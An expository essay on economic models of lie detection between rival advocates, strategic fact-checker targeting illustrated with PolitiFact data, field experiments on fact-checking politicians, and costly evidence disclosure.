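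When two advocates contradict each other, the judge cannot fully trust both. If the same detector applies to both, the judge can toss a coin when they disagree and neither is flagged, so a lie that gets past the detector wins only half the time. The condition tA + tB ≥ 1 then becomes q ≥ 1/(1 + 2c), or q ≥ 1/2 when the penalty c is 1/2. If the penalty equalled the value of winning, the detector would have to catch half of a lone advocate's lies to deter lying, but only a third with two rivals. Without any penalty, only a perfect detector would deter lying in either case.

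The two detection rates need not be equal. If the detector on A catches 60% of A's lies, the detector on B needs to catch only a third of B's for both advocates to be honest. If B is not checked at all, the detector on A must catch two thirds of A's lies, and the judge must side with A in every unflagged disagreement. B then stays honest because a lie would gain nothing.

Detection and rivalry therefore change from complements to substitutes as the detector improves. Raising the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 20 points with both advocates present and about 7 with either alone. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds nothing with both, because they are already honest, but adds 27 points with A alone and 13 with B alone.

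Just below a detection rate of one half, B lies about every good project, A lies about half the bad ones, and the judge is right about 83% of the time. Just above it, nobody lies. It would be unwise to read much into this jump, because real people don't know detection rates that precisely, and the honest outcome depends on how the judge would treat a disagreement that never happens. At a rate of exactly one half, both sides stay honest only if the judge would settle a disagreement with a fair coin, since leaning even slightly towards one side would tempt that side to lie. At a rate of 0.6, any r between a quarter and three quarters keeps both sides honest.

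### False alarms

Suppose the detector also flags 5% of true statements, and anyone flagged receives the penalty, whether or not they lied. When the advocates disagree, the judge may now see a flag on A, on B, on both or on neither. With both detection rates at 0.4, the judge should rule against an advocate if only that advocate is flagged, and should treat two flags the same as none. A still lies about half of the bad projects. The judge gets 195 of the 900 projects wrong instead of 180, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78.3%.

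When both advocates face the same detector, the outcome depends on the gap between how often it flags lies and how often it flags true statements. A detector that flags 40% of lies and 5% of truths gives the judge the same accuracy as one that flags 35% of lies and no truths. For both advocates to be honest, the gap has to reach 50 percentage points, so a detector that flags 5% of truths has to flag at least 55% of lies.

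This no longer holds when detection is weak. At a detection rate of 0.1 with 5% false alarms, A lies about every bad project, because A might win if the detector wrongly flags B, and A could be wrongly penalized even if it conceded. The judge's accuracy drops from 70% to 66.8%, almost back to the default. In Min and Ederer's model with one advocate, rare false alarms hurt only the advocate. The results differ because the judge in the small game was already gaining something from the detector.

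False alarms undermine honesty most when there is only one advocate. If a lone A never lied, the judge would know that every flag on A was a mistake and would ignore it, so A could lie and win every time. Complete honesty is therefore impossible at any detection rate while c is 1/2. Even so, at a detection rate of 0.7, A would lie about only roughly 21 of the 600 bad projects, and the judge would be right 97.6% of the time. With two advocates, complete honesty is still possible, because when they disagree the judge knows that one of them has lied and can use a flag to decide which one to suspect.

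An advocate's honesty can also depend on which kind of error a detector makes. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) models one sender facing a detector with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and measures how often the sender's message is true. In the range where the sender mixes truth and lies, the share of true messages stays below one half for some detectors and above it for others, even though all the detectors flag lies more often than truths.

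### One detector for both advocates

A single fact-checker often serves both sides, and if there are no false alarms, it works as well as two separate ones. In any disagreement only one statement is false, so the shared checker never has a second lie to miss. A shared investigation that uncovers the truth about the project with probability q is likewise equivalent to two detectors that each catch lies at rate q. With false alarms and equal rates on both sides, the gap between how often lies are flagged and how often true statements are flagged still determines the judge's accuracy at moderate strengths such as 0.4, whether or not the errors on the two sides tend to occur together.

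Suppose instead that the truth can be established for 40% of projects and never for the rest, and that the advocates know in advance which are which but the judge does not. The advocates would then be honest about every checkable project and lie freely about the others. The judge would be right 80% of the time, as in the last row of the first table, but the detector would never catch anyone. Making more projects checkable would steadily improve the rulings, but there would no longer be a point at which everyone turns honest, because no penalty can deter advocates from lies they know can't be caught. Tax advisers and experienced litigators probably have some of this knowledge, so the figure of one half is better read as the most that a shared detector could achieve by deterrence.

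A detector that can only be pointed at one advocate at a time raises the separate question of whom the checker would choose.

### Published models nearby

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give each of two opposed advocates a detector that catches lies at a fixed rate. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) probably comes closest. It compares one biased source with two opposed ones in Vaccari's earlier setting, where bigger lies reduce a source's payoff more and no lies are flagged.

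Sanesi and Vaccari's main result still resembles the table. Adding an opposed source helps the judge if that source faces a high enough cost of lying. As that cost rises, the errors the new source introduces disappear, but it still restrains the original source. In the small game, adding B lowers the share of projects the judge gets wrong by exactly qB/3, so an unchecked B adds nothing. This result requires that the detector catch no more than half of A's lies and that tA + tB be below 1. Sanesi and Vaccari write that "Plurality and accountability are complements", and this holds in the small game over that range.

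Sanesi and Vaccari's penalty works gradually and by deterrence alone. In the small game, the penalty has no effect on accuracy below the honesty threshold, where all the improvement comes from the information from flags. Above the threshold, the threat of a flag is enough to deter lying. A model with lies of different sizes and a detector on each side would presumably show both effects at once, and the sudden jump at the threshold might well become gradual.

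Two of Sanesi and Vaccari's cautions apply here. In some equilibria, a single source can leave a very sceptical judge almost fully informed, so the value of competition depends on which equilibria one compares. They therefore apply the same selection rule to both settings. This problem does not arise in the small game because, apart from borderline cases, its rules give a single outcome for each pair of positive rates. Sanesi and Vaccari also show that better rulings need not raise total welfare, because the advocates' payoffs and the cost of lying count too. Going from the first row of the table to the last improves the judge's accuracy by ten points but quadruples the penalties the advocates pay.

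A judge's private knowledge can act as a detector. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge with a private signal about the truth hears an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. A judge with a more precise signal is more likely to tell the two apart and so learn the truth for certain, but a judge with a less precise signal gets a larger average reduction in uncertainty. Whether the speakers and the judge's own information reinforce each other therefore depends on how one measures learning, much as the answer in the small game depends on the range of detection rates.

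If nobody has to draw conclusions from the absence of a flag, fines behave more as one would expect. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) analyses two teams, each with a manager and a contestant, who may cheat and face an expected fine. When the fine is negligible, all four cheat, while under other conditions only some or none of them do. In the small game, A could lie more as detection improved because the judge became more trusting, but the contest has no such judge.

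An older literature on lobbying comes closest to having all the parts of this game. Rasmusen describes a 1992 model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which two opposing lobbyists can gather information about what voters want. The legislator may check their claims, and a lobbyist caught lying pays a fixed penalty. Austen-Smith and Wright conclude that lobbying helps the legislator and on average brings decisions closer to voters' wishes, though it sometimes causes mistakes. A later comment, *Competitive Lobbying for a Legislators Vote* (1997), argues that part of the analysis confused being informed with being informative, and corrects it. The corrected version still supports a main conclusion of the original, that often only one of two competing groups lobbies, typically the one at a disadvantage beforehand.

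In the small game, an advocate who doesn't claim to be right has conceded, so neither side can win by staying silent. A lobbyist favoured by the default ruling can, and B would have good reason to do the same. With both rates at 0.1, B wins 840 of the 900 projects by speaking and pays penalties for 30 caught lies. If B could stay silent and let the judge hear only A, B would win about 867 and pay nothing, and the judge would be right 67% of the time instead of 70%. The judge therefore gains from a checked rival only if the favoured side can be made to argue its case, which a court can do and a legislator usually cannot.

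## Two politicians and a fact-checker who can check only one

In the small game, each advocate had their own detector, and the detection rates did not depend on what the advocates did. A fact-checking organisation rarely has the capacity to check both sides. When two politicians make competing claims, it has to choose whose claim to examine, and both politicians can guess the likely choice. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) model this choice in *Why Us and not Them?*. Their checker always reaches the right verdict on the claim it examines, so a lie goes undetected only when the checker is examining the other politician's claim.

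The model always has two candidates, so it can't show whether detection adds more or less when an advocate has a rival than when there is none. It is more useful for showing how both sides' honesty changes when a checker gives one of them more attention.

### Two claims and one check

Politicians L and R compete for votes on an issue. At least one of them has a true fact that supports their side, and both may. The probability that only L has one is pl, and the probability that only R has one is pr. If pl = 0.4 and pr = 0.3, then out of 1,000 issues, on average, only L has a true fact on 400, only R has one on 300, and both have one on 300.

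A politician who has a true fact reports it, and one who doesn't can either concede or make one up. If only one politician reports a fact, voters know it is true and nobody needs to check it. If both do, the fact-checker picks one of the two claims and publishes whether it is true.

The voters act as the judge. They would rather elect a politician whose claim is true, but they also prefer one candidate for reasons unrelated to the issue, and the model draws this preference at random just before the vote. A politician with a weaker claim can therefore win. For example, a politician whose claim looks 50% likely to be true wins a quarter of the time against a rival whose claim is certainly true. Winning is worth 1. A politician whose lie the checker exposes loses the election and bears a penalty c, which covers shame and lasting damage to their reputation.

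Without a checker, both politicians report a fact on every issue, because a politician who concedes is certain to lose. They tell 700 lies over 1,000 issues. Voters learn nothing from these reports, and a politician without a true fact wins 345 of the elections.

### How confirming one fact casts doubt on another

Suppose L always invents a fact when L lacks one, and R does so three times in four. These are the equilibrium rates when c is 0.1. Both then report a fact on 900 issues. Both are telling the truth on 300 of these, only L is lying on another 300, and only R is lying on the remaining 300, so each claim has a 67% chance of being true before any check.

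If the checker confirms L's fact, voters can rule out the 300 issues on which L was lying. R's fact is true on 300 of the remaining 600, so voters' trust in it falls from 67% to 50%, although nobody has checked it. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois call this cross-updating. It can also help the unchecked side. When the checker exposes L's lie, voters know that R's fact is true, because at least one of the two must be.

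Cross-updating determines how much a politician gains by lying. If R lies, the lie can go undetected only if the checker picks L. L's claim is then certain to be true, because R has no fact. Voters see a confirmed claim from L and an unchecked one from R. The chance that they still believe R depends on how often R lies in general, not on how often L lies.

### Why a neutral checker finds equal shares of lies

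The simplest checker in the model wants to catch lies and doesn't care whose. Suppose L's claims were more likely to be false than R's. The checker would then examine L every time, and L would stop lying because every lie would be exposed. R, unchecked, would lie at every opportunity. But R's claims would then be more likely to be false, so the checker would do better to examine R. The same argument applies with L and R swapped.

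So the checker can't settle on either politician. They will divide their attention only if both claims are equally likely to be false. If fl and fr are the probabilities that L and R invent a fact when they lack one, the condition is

pr · fl = pl · fr.

R lacks a true fact more often than L does, so when R lacks one, it must invent one less often, at three quarters of L's rate with these numbers. The side with fewer true facts therefore doesn't end up with a worse record, because the threat of extra scrutiny deters it from lying more.

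The politicians' own incentives fix the actual rates. Conceding earns nothing. If σ is the probability that the checker picks a given politician, and ρ is the voters' trust in an unexamined claim after the checker has confirmed the other one, that politician is indifferent between lying and conceding when

σ · c = (1 − σ) · ρ/2.

With a neutral checker, both sides lie on the same number of issues, so ρ is the same for both. Both can be indifferent only if the checker divides its attention evenly between them, and ρ must then equal 2c.

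At c = 0.3, this gives ρ = 0.6. Both sides are truthful on 300 issues, and 300 is 60% of 500, so each side must lie on 200. When they lack a fact, L therefore lies 67% of the time and R lies 50%.

At c = 0.1, ρ would have to be 0.2, which would take 1,200 lies from each side, more than either has the opportunity to tell. L instead lies on all 300 issues where L lacks a fact, and R also tells 300 lies, using 75% of its 400 chances. Trust in an unexamined claim is then 50%, and the checker has to pick R 71% of the time to keep R indifferent between lying and not lying. L is checked only 29% of the time, so L has no reason to stop lying.

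| Checker | Penalty c | L lies (of 300 chances) | R lies (of 400 chances) | Share of checks on R | Elections won without a true fact (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 300 | 400 | none | 345 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 300 | 300 | 71% | 75 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 60 |
| Checks only L | any | 0 | 400 | 0% | 86 |
| Best for voters | 0.1 | 300 | 0 | 83% | 63 |
| Best for voters | 0.3 | 300 | 0 | 63% | 47 |

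The neutral checker reduces lying at both penalties, whereas a detector could make a lone advocate bound by a promise lie more. When the penalty c is below 0.25, raising it moves the checker's attention from R towards an even split but, as in the small game, doesn't change how often anyone lies. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the split stays even and a heavier penalty reduces lying. At 0.5 and above, nobody lies.

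At c = 0.1, a third of each side's claims are false, and R lies less often than L despite having more chances to. The checker examines about 643 of R's claims and finds 214 false, and examines 257 of L's and finds 86 false. A casual reader who counted exposures in the published record would wrongly conclude that R was two and a half times as dishonest.

### Checkers who take sides

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois also consider a partisan checker, who gains 1 from exposing a lie by R and some amount b from confirming a true statement by L. With the probabilities above, if b is at least 0.57, the partisan checker examines only L. L never lies, because the checker would expose every lie. R lies on all 400 issues where R lacks a fact. The checker publishes only confirmations of L's statements, so a reader would see a perfect score for L and no verdict on R.

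This harms voters less than one might expect. A politician without a true fact wins 86 elections, compared with 75 under a neutral checker at c = 0.1 and 345 with no checker. This is in large part because L is honest and concedes 300 issues on which R is right. On the issues where R lies, voters can compare L's confirmed fact with R's unchecked claim, and R wins only about a fifth of the time.

The partisan checker doesn't help L win more often either. L wins 55% of elections under every checker in the table, the same as with no checker. A check raises trust in a claim as often as voters' prior beliefs imply, and voters in the model respond linearly to trust, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The bias changes only which elections L wins. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois acknowledge that this result depends on a convenient assumption about how voters' other preferences are distributed,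 and that their model isn't suited to a checker who wants to swing elections.

Suppose the checker has a milder bias and wants to catch lies on both sides, but values catching one by L 1.2 times as much. This checker will examine R only if L's claims are false less often than R's. At c = 0.3, L lies 61% of the time when L lacks a fact, down from 67% under a neutral checker, while R's rate rises from 50% to 55%. The bias against L therefore makes L more honest and gives L the better published record. The voters lose nothing, since a politician without a true fact still wins 60 elections.

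The politician the checker is keener to catch doesn't always lie less. At c = 0.1 with the same mild bias, L still lies at every opportunity. L's record improves relative to R's only because R now lies 90% of the time instead of 75%.

In all these cases, turning the checker towards one politician makes the other lie more, or at least no less. In the small game, by contrast, a better detector on B led A to lie less. One reason for the difference is that a checker who can make only one check must take it from R to give it to L. Another is that R's prospects depend only on R's own reputation and the chance of a check, not on how many of L's lies go undetected.

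### What would serve voters best

Voters do best when the fact-checker checks R, the side more likely to lack a fact, just often enough that R gains nothing by lying, and spends the remaining checks on L. R's share of the checks must be 1/(1 + 2c), or 83% when c is 0.1. R then never lies, and L lies on all 300 issues where L lacks a fact. The total number of lies is half what it would be with a neutral checker.

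Of the 600 issues on which both politicians report a fact, the checker examines R's claim on 500 and finds it true every time. On the other 100 it checks L's claim and finds 50 lies. A neutral checker would find 300 lies on the same 1,000 issues. An organisation that judged itself by the number of falsehoods it found would therefore drop this policy. So would one that chose its targets only after hearing the claims, because by then R's claims are certain to be true. The checker must commit to the policy in advance, as Min and Ederer's advocate must commit to a reporting rule.

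Bias can serve the same purpose as commitment when a checker can't commit to a policy. A checker who cares very little about L's lies and nearly always prefers to catch R comes close to the best policy, because R has to be almost entirely honest before this checker will check L. The same is true of a partisan of L who gains almost nothing from confirming L's facts. Once the penalty reaches about 0.35, the division of checks between L and R stops mattering over a wide range, and a neutral checker does as well as any checker could.

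### PolitiFact's record

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois designed the model to interpret data from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. They counted the statements it rated between January 2009 and January 2013, when it published about three times as much as its competitors. They used OpenAI's software to sort the speakers by party and dropped those without a clear affiliation. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. The paper counts "half true" as false, and by that measure PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones false.

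Some people think this gap shows that Republicans said more false things, and others think PolitiFact went looking for Republican falsehoods. In the model, a neutral checker would have found equal shares even if Republicans had been short of true facts far more often, because Republicans would have responded to the extra scrutiny. A larger penalty for one party would not change this, since the checker doesn't consider the penalty when comparing the two claims. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois therefore reject a neutral checker, which leaves two rival explanations, one in which PolitiFact sympathizes with Republicans and one in which it sympathizes with Democrats.

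One explanation is that PolitiFact was strongly biased towards Democrats and liked to confirm their statements and expose Republican ones. The other is that it was mildly biased against Democrats, caring about lies on both sides but somewhat more about Democratic ones. Its readers leaned left and probably heard more claims from Democrats, so it might well have had this second preference if it wanted to correct what they believed. Both explanations require a low penalty.

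Their formulas show that no count of published verdicts could distinguish between the two. In the mild-bias case, the ratio of the two false shares equals the extra value the checker places on catching a Democrat, which is 1.23 for PolitiFact's figures. If L is the Democrats, pl and pr stay at 0.4 and 0.3, and c is 0.12, the Republican lies 92% of the time when short of a fact, the Democrat always lies when short of one, and 65% of the checks go to Republicans, as they did at PolitiFact. A checker who favours the Democrats and gains 0.55 from confirming a Democratic fact would produce the same behaviour, including the same number of lies on each side.

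Andreottola and Louis-Sidois write that the strong-bias explanation would also work if Democrats were more likely to lack a fact. Their formulas don't support this. In the equilibrium that fits PolitiFact's record, the Democrat already lies at every opportunity, so the Republican can tell more lies only by having more opportunities. In the example they plot for this case, the Republican would have to lie with a probability of 4. Both explanations therefore require that Republicans lacked true facts more often, which is part of what PolitiFact's critics dispute.

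The model's percentages don't match PolitiFact's in any case. At most one of two competing facts can be false in the model, so the two sides' false shares can't add up to more than 100%, but PolitiFact's add up to 125%. With the values above, the model gives 38% and 31%, while PolitiFact found 69% and 56%. The broad definition of "false" may explain some of the mismatch, but the model is at best a guide to the direction of the gap between the two sides.

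Evidence about the checkers themselves might help to separate the explanations. Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, studied the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all attached to media outlets and committed to non-partisanship. He found that their choices reflected the slant of their outlets, and that they were less likely to check people and organisations on their own side. This makes a partisan preference believable in general, but it is weak evidence about PolitiFact, which works in a different country and media market.

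### Where the model is weakest

The cross-updating arises because the model assumes that at least one politician has a true fact. If L and R still have facts 70% and 60% of the time, but independently of each other, confirming L's fact reveals nothing about R's. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, complete honesty then becomes possible once c passes about 0.24, compared with 0.5 in the main model. This is partly because a politician who invents a fact when the rival has none is the only one presenting a fact, and so is certain to be checked. But between about 0.24 and 0.30 there is also an equilibrium in which L always lies when short of a fact and R sometimes does, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium would occur.

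If at most one politician can have a fact, complete honesty is possible however small the penalty is. Confirming one claim then proves the other false, so a liar loses whichever claim the checker examines. Lies get through in the main model because both politicians can have a fact on the same issue. Confirming one side's fact then leaves the other side's claim in doubt, so a lie can be mistaken for a second truth.

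Real voters may not reason like the voters in the model, who always reject a politician caught lying unless the rival is just as bad. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight panel experiments in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Fact-checks reliably improved people's factual knowledge, but their effects on attitudes were "minuscule". If being caught lying loses a politician so few votes, almost all of the deterrence must come from c.

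There is also some reason to doubt that voters cross-update. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks of false fraud claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor reduced false beliefs about that election, but they found no evidence that people drew wider conclusions from the checks. They didn't test whether confirming one candidate's claim lowers trust in the opponent's, which is a different inference and perhaps an easier one when the two claims appear side by side. If voters didn't make that inference, R's unexamined claim at c = 0.1 would keep its 67% credibility after a check on L, and an undetected lie would win a third of the time instead of a quarter.

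The model also assumes that the checker examines one side of every contested issue, but in practice most claims go unexamined. Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reviewed more than 970 fact-checks and found that the vast majority of state and local politicians were not checked in any of them. The most-checked politician, Governor Kim Reynolds of Iowa, had 28 claims examined. If a liar faces a 2% chance of a check, and two unexamined claims are equally believable, the penalty must be more than 20 times the value of winning to deter lying.

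*Why Us and not Them?* assumes that the fact-checker's verdict always arrives before the vote. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* proposes a theory in which politicians tell more falsehoods as an election approaches, because the electoral reward is nearer and a check is more likely to come too late. A lie told in the last week might bring the full penalty after the vote and still win the election.

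Finally, politicians in the model can only state a fact or concede. Real politicians can also be vague, and the field evidence suggests that they use this option.

### Politicians who know that someone is watching

*The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) reports a field experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate. Between August and October 2012, before the November election, the researchers sent one group three letters reminding them that PolitiFact was operating in their state and describing how a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election. The letters included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third received nothing.

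From late August to election day, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators who had received the warning (1.3%), compared with 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warning therefore cut public criticism by a little more than half. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that warned legislators spoke less or received less press coverage, so the letters don't seem to have simply silenced them.

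The numbers behind this result are very small. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the period, and the difference in its negative ratings alone (4 legislators against 14) was not statistically significant. For the combined measure, the p-value is 0.028 in the regression and just under 0.07 in a simpler exact test. Both tests are one-sided, so they count only evidence that the letters helped. A few legislators moving from one group to the other would have changed the conclusion. The outcome also measures honesty only indirectly, since it counts public criticism and misses falsehoods that nobody challenged.

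*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma 2023) reports a later, less encouraging attempt at a similar experiment. The treatment was built around a partnership between local media and fact-checkers, and the study looked at legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. It found only limited evidence of any effect, even among legislators in the media markets that the partnership covered.

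Both of these experiments warned politicians about checks, whereas Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, arranged for real ones. They worked with Pagella Politica, the leading Italian fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. Mattozzi and colleagues explained in an earlier version that the sample left out party leaders and ministers because choosing at random whether to check a prime minister could have damaged the organisation's reputation for impartiality.

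In each of ten weeks, the researchers drew one politician at random from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then drew one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. Advertisements for the verdict appeared on popular websites viewed around the parliament building, so that politicians who had not been checked would also know about it. The researchers then counted every statement by the 55 politicians carried by the main Italian news agencies.

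The ten checked politicians averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week before being checked. Afterwards, they made about 0.38 fewer a week than expected from the comparison group, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers drew from politicians who had just had a bad week. Those who were eligible in the same week but not drawn also made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, though their average drop was less than half as large. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the checked politicians only with others who had been eligible that week, the effect shrank to about 0.27. They also reran the analysis 1,100 times, each time assigning the check to a different eligible politician, and no rerun produced a drop as large as the real one.

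The checked politicians made about as many correct statements as before, so they didn't replace their incorrect statements with correct ones. They made about 6.5 fewer statements a week in total, from a base of about 52, although this estimate is less certain. A larger share of their statements was impossible to verify. In Min and Ederer's model, a lone advocate escapes detection in much the same way when vague statements are allowed.

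The Italian results also raise a problem for the theory. In *Why Us and not Them?*, politicians are honest because their next claim might be checked. But Pagella Politica rarely goes back to the same mid-ranking politician. Among the 11 in the sample with more than one earlier negative check, the typical gap was 98 days, and the experiment's rules excluded a second check. A politician who understood this would have become less careful after the first one. Mattozzi and colleagues think it more likely that each further exposure hurts more than the last, through its effect on voters' patience, the politician's career or their self-image. Politicians with a negative check in the previous year responded more strongly, by 0.36 of a standard deviation compared with 0.22 for the others, though only ten politicians were checked in all.

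Lim estimates in *Can Fact-checking Prevent Politicians from Lying?* that a "false" rating makes an American presidential candidate 9.5 percentage points less likely to repeat the claim.

### The rivals nobody checked

All of this evidence concerns politicians who were checked or warned. The model also predicts that a politician will lie more when the fact-checker checks the opponent, but neither field experiment measured that directly.

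Nyhan and Reifler compared legislators who had received the warning with others who hadn't, and assumed that a letter to one legislator had no effect on anyone else. Their sample consisted of sitting legislators, so it probably excluded most of their election opponents. They thought that if word of the letters spread, it would most likely make the other legislators more careful, in which case the experiment understates the effect. If the others instead became bolder, part of the gap between 1.3% and 2.8% would come from their extra falsehoods. Either effect is less likely because the legislatures were out of session and the legislators were back in their districts.

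Mattozzi and colleagues looked for effects on other politicians but did not test rivals separately. They found no change among colleagues in the same party, or in the same party and chamber. Members of the same parliamentary committees, who include both allies and opponents, made 0.032 more incorrect statements per week after a check, on a base of 0.06. The estimate isn't statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a slight fall to more than a doubling. The test could easily miss a rise among opponents, particularly if allies on the same committee became more careful at the same time. A proper test of the prediction would take pairs of candidates running against each other, check one of each pair at random, and count the other's false statements.

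## Two advocates who can hide evidence but not fake it

The Italian politicians said less after a check, which is a natural response to a detector that catches only falsehoods. But regulators sometimes punish silence. In January 2015 the American road-safety agency fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) use this fine as an example of the cost of hiding evidence, and work out how a rival changes what an advocate hides.

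In their model, each of two advocates may have found a piece of evidence about the project. An advocate with evidence either shows it or claims to have found nothing. The judge can verify any evidence an advocate shows, so advocates can't fake evidence, but they also can't prove that they found nothing. The two advocates' findings are independent given the truth about the project, like two separate tests of it.

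The supporter's payoff is the judge's final belief that the project is good, from 0 to 1, and the opponent's payoff rises as that belief falls. This suits an advocate whose chance of winning rises in proportion to the judge's confidence. An advocate may also bear a cost for showing evidence, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret, or for hiding it, such as a fine. Only the difference between the two costs matters.

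### What the judge infers from silence

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Kartik and colleagues. Suppose half of 900 projects are good and the supporter finds evidence on 675 of the 900. Each piece of evidence would leave the judge somewhere from 0% to 100% sure that the project is good, with every level equally likely. With no costs, the supporter shows any evidence that would leave the judge more confident than silence would, and hides the rest.

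The cut-off depends on how the judge interprets silence, which in turn depends on the cut-off. If the supporter hides all evidence that puts the chance of a good project below one third, the judge faces silence on 450 projects. On 225 of these, the supporter has no evidence, and the project is as likely to be good as bad. On the other 225, the supporter is hiding evidence that puts the chance at one sixth on average. In total, 150 of the 450 projects are good, so the judge who faces silence puts the chance at one third, which is exactly the cut-off. At any other cut-off, the judge's estimate after silence would differ from the cut-off, and the supporter would want to change it.

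Hiding works only because the supporter might have found nothing. If the judge knew that the supporter always had evidence, they would take silence to mean that the evidence was bad. A supporter with the least bad of the hidden evidence would then do better to show it. The same would be true of the remaining evidence, until nothing stayed hidden.

### Why a rival changes nothing when messages are free

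The supporter's cut-off stays at one third when there is also an opponent who finds evidence just as often and shows it only when it makes the project look bad enough. At the cut-off, the supporter holds the same belief as a judge who has been shown no evidence. Someone who shares the judge's belief can't expect new information to raise or lower it on average, so the supporter expects the opponent's message to leave the judge at one third on average. Showing stronger evidence gives the judge a higher starting belief, and therefore a higher final belief whatever the opponent produces.

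The judge still gains from the opponent's own evidence, even though the opponent's presence doesn't make the supporter any more open. The judge's squared error, the square of the gap between the judge's belief and the truth, would average 0.25 for a judge who knew nothing. In the example it is 0.204 with the supporter alone and 0.170 with both advocates.

### Expecting other people to come round

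Costs change this because they make the supporter and the judge disagree at the cut-off. The argument then depends on how one person expects new information to change another's belief.

Suppose the judge thinks a project is 70% likely to be good, while an advocate who knows more puts it at 60%. The judge is about to see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. A "good" result would move the judge to 90% and a "bad" one to 37%. The judge gives a "good" result a 62% chance, so the judge's expected belief after the test is still 70%. The advocate gives it only a 56% chance, and so expects the judge's belief to average 0.56 × 0.903 + 0.44 × 0.368, or about 67%.

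With a test that is right 90% of the time, the advocate would expect the judge's belief to end at about 64%. With a perfect test the advocate would expect 60%, because the judge would finish at either 100% or 0% and the advocate gives the first a 60% chance. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when there are only two possible truths, each person expects information to bring the other's belief closer to their own, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. This holds for any two starting beliefs, as long as both people agree on how reliable the information is. In the example, the judge likewise expects the advocate's belief to rise towards 70%.

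In the disclosure game, the opponent's message takes the place of the test.

### When hiding is costly

Suppose hiding evidence carries a penalty of 0.1, equal to ten percentage points of the judge's belief. A lone supporter then lowers the cut-off to 24%. If the supporter stays silent, the judge's belief is 34%, so hiding evidence at the cut-off raises it by ten points, just enough to offset the penalty.

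With an opponent present, a supporter holding this evidence knows that silence would leave the judge too optimistic, and so expects the opponent's message to lower the judge's belief, from 34% to a little under 33% on average. Hiding the evidence is then no longer worthwhile, so the supporter shows it. The more the opponent reveals, the larger this expected drop and the stronger the supporter's reason to reveal. The same is true for the opponent, so the two sides' disclosures are strategic complements.

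| Cost of each message | Lone supporter hides evidence below | Supporter with an opponent hides evidence below | Hidden by lone supporter (of 675) | Hidden by supporter with an opponent (of 675) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 225 | 225 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 24% | 23% | 163 | 152 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 44% | 46% | 298 | 311 |

Kartik and colleagues prove that when hiding evidence carries a penalty, a second advocate always helps the judge, both by adding evidence and by leading the first to reveal more. Each further advocate helps in the same way.

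In the illustration, a penalty for hiding evidence improves the judge's accuracy more when a rival is present. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to make every advocate show everything, which cuts the judge's squared error from 0.204 to 0.188 with the supporter alone and from 0.170 to 0.144 with both advocates. The gain is larger with both partly because the penalty makes two advocates show everything instead of one.

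Small penalties, however, barely reduce the squared error. A penalty of 0.1 cuts it by about 0.0002 with one advocate and 0.0006 with two. The evidence it brings out is mildly unfavourable, and the judge had already inferred something close to that from silence.

### When showing is costly

If showing evidence costs 0.1 and hiding it is free, a lone supporter shows only evidence that would put the judge's belief above 44%. Silence leaves the judge at 34%, which is too pessimistic when the supporter's evidence is at the cut-off. If there is also an opponent, a supporter at the cut-off expects the opponent's message to correct some of this error, raising the judge's belief to nearly 36% on average. Staying silent to save the cost then becomes more attractive. The disclosures are strategic substitutes, meaning that each side reveals less when the other reveals more. This happens even though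 the opponent wants the project rejected.

At this cost the judge is still much better off with two advocates, but Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which the judge is worse off with two. Half the projects are good, and each advocate finds evidence on 80% of all projects. Of that evidence, 30% is conclusive, and the rest is weak and right 70% of the time. Showing either kind costs an advocate 0.36.

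Across 1,000 projects, a lone supporter shows 120 pieces of conclusive evidence and 280 pieces of weak evidence, all favourable. If the supporter shows nothing, the judge believes the project is 31% likely to be good. Weak favourable evidence raises that to 70%, a gain of 39 points for a cost equal to 36 points.

Suppose an opponent is added, and the supporter has weak favourable evidence and believes 70%. If the supporter stays silent, the judge's belief is 31%, and the supporter expects the opponent's message to raise it to 34%. The gain from showing the evidence therefore drops to just under 36 points, so the supporter hides it. Once the judge realises that the supporter hides favourable evidence too, silence lowers the judge's belief less, and showing weak evidence gains even less. In the only equilibrium, each advocate shows only conclusive evidence for their own side.

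The judge then learns the truth about 240 projects and nothing about the other 760. Squared error rises from 0.1864 with the supporter alone to 0.19 with both advocates. The difference looks larger if the judge only has to call each project good or bad. The judge would then call 732 projects correctly after hearing only the supporter, and about 620 after hearing both.

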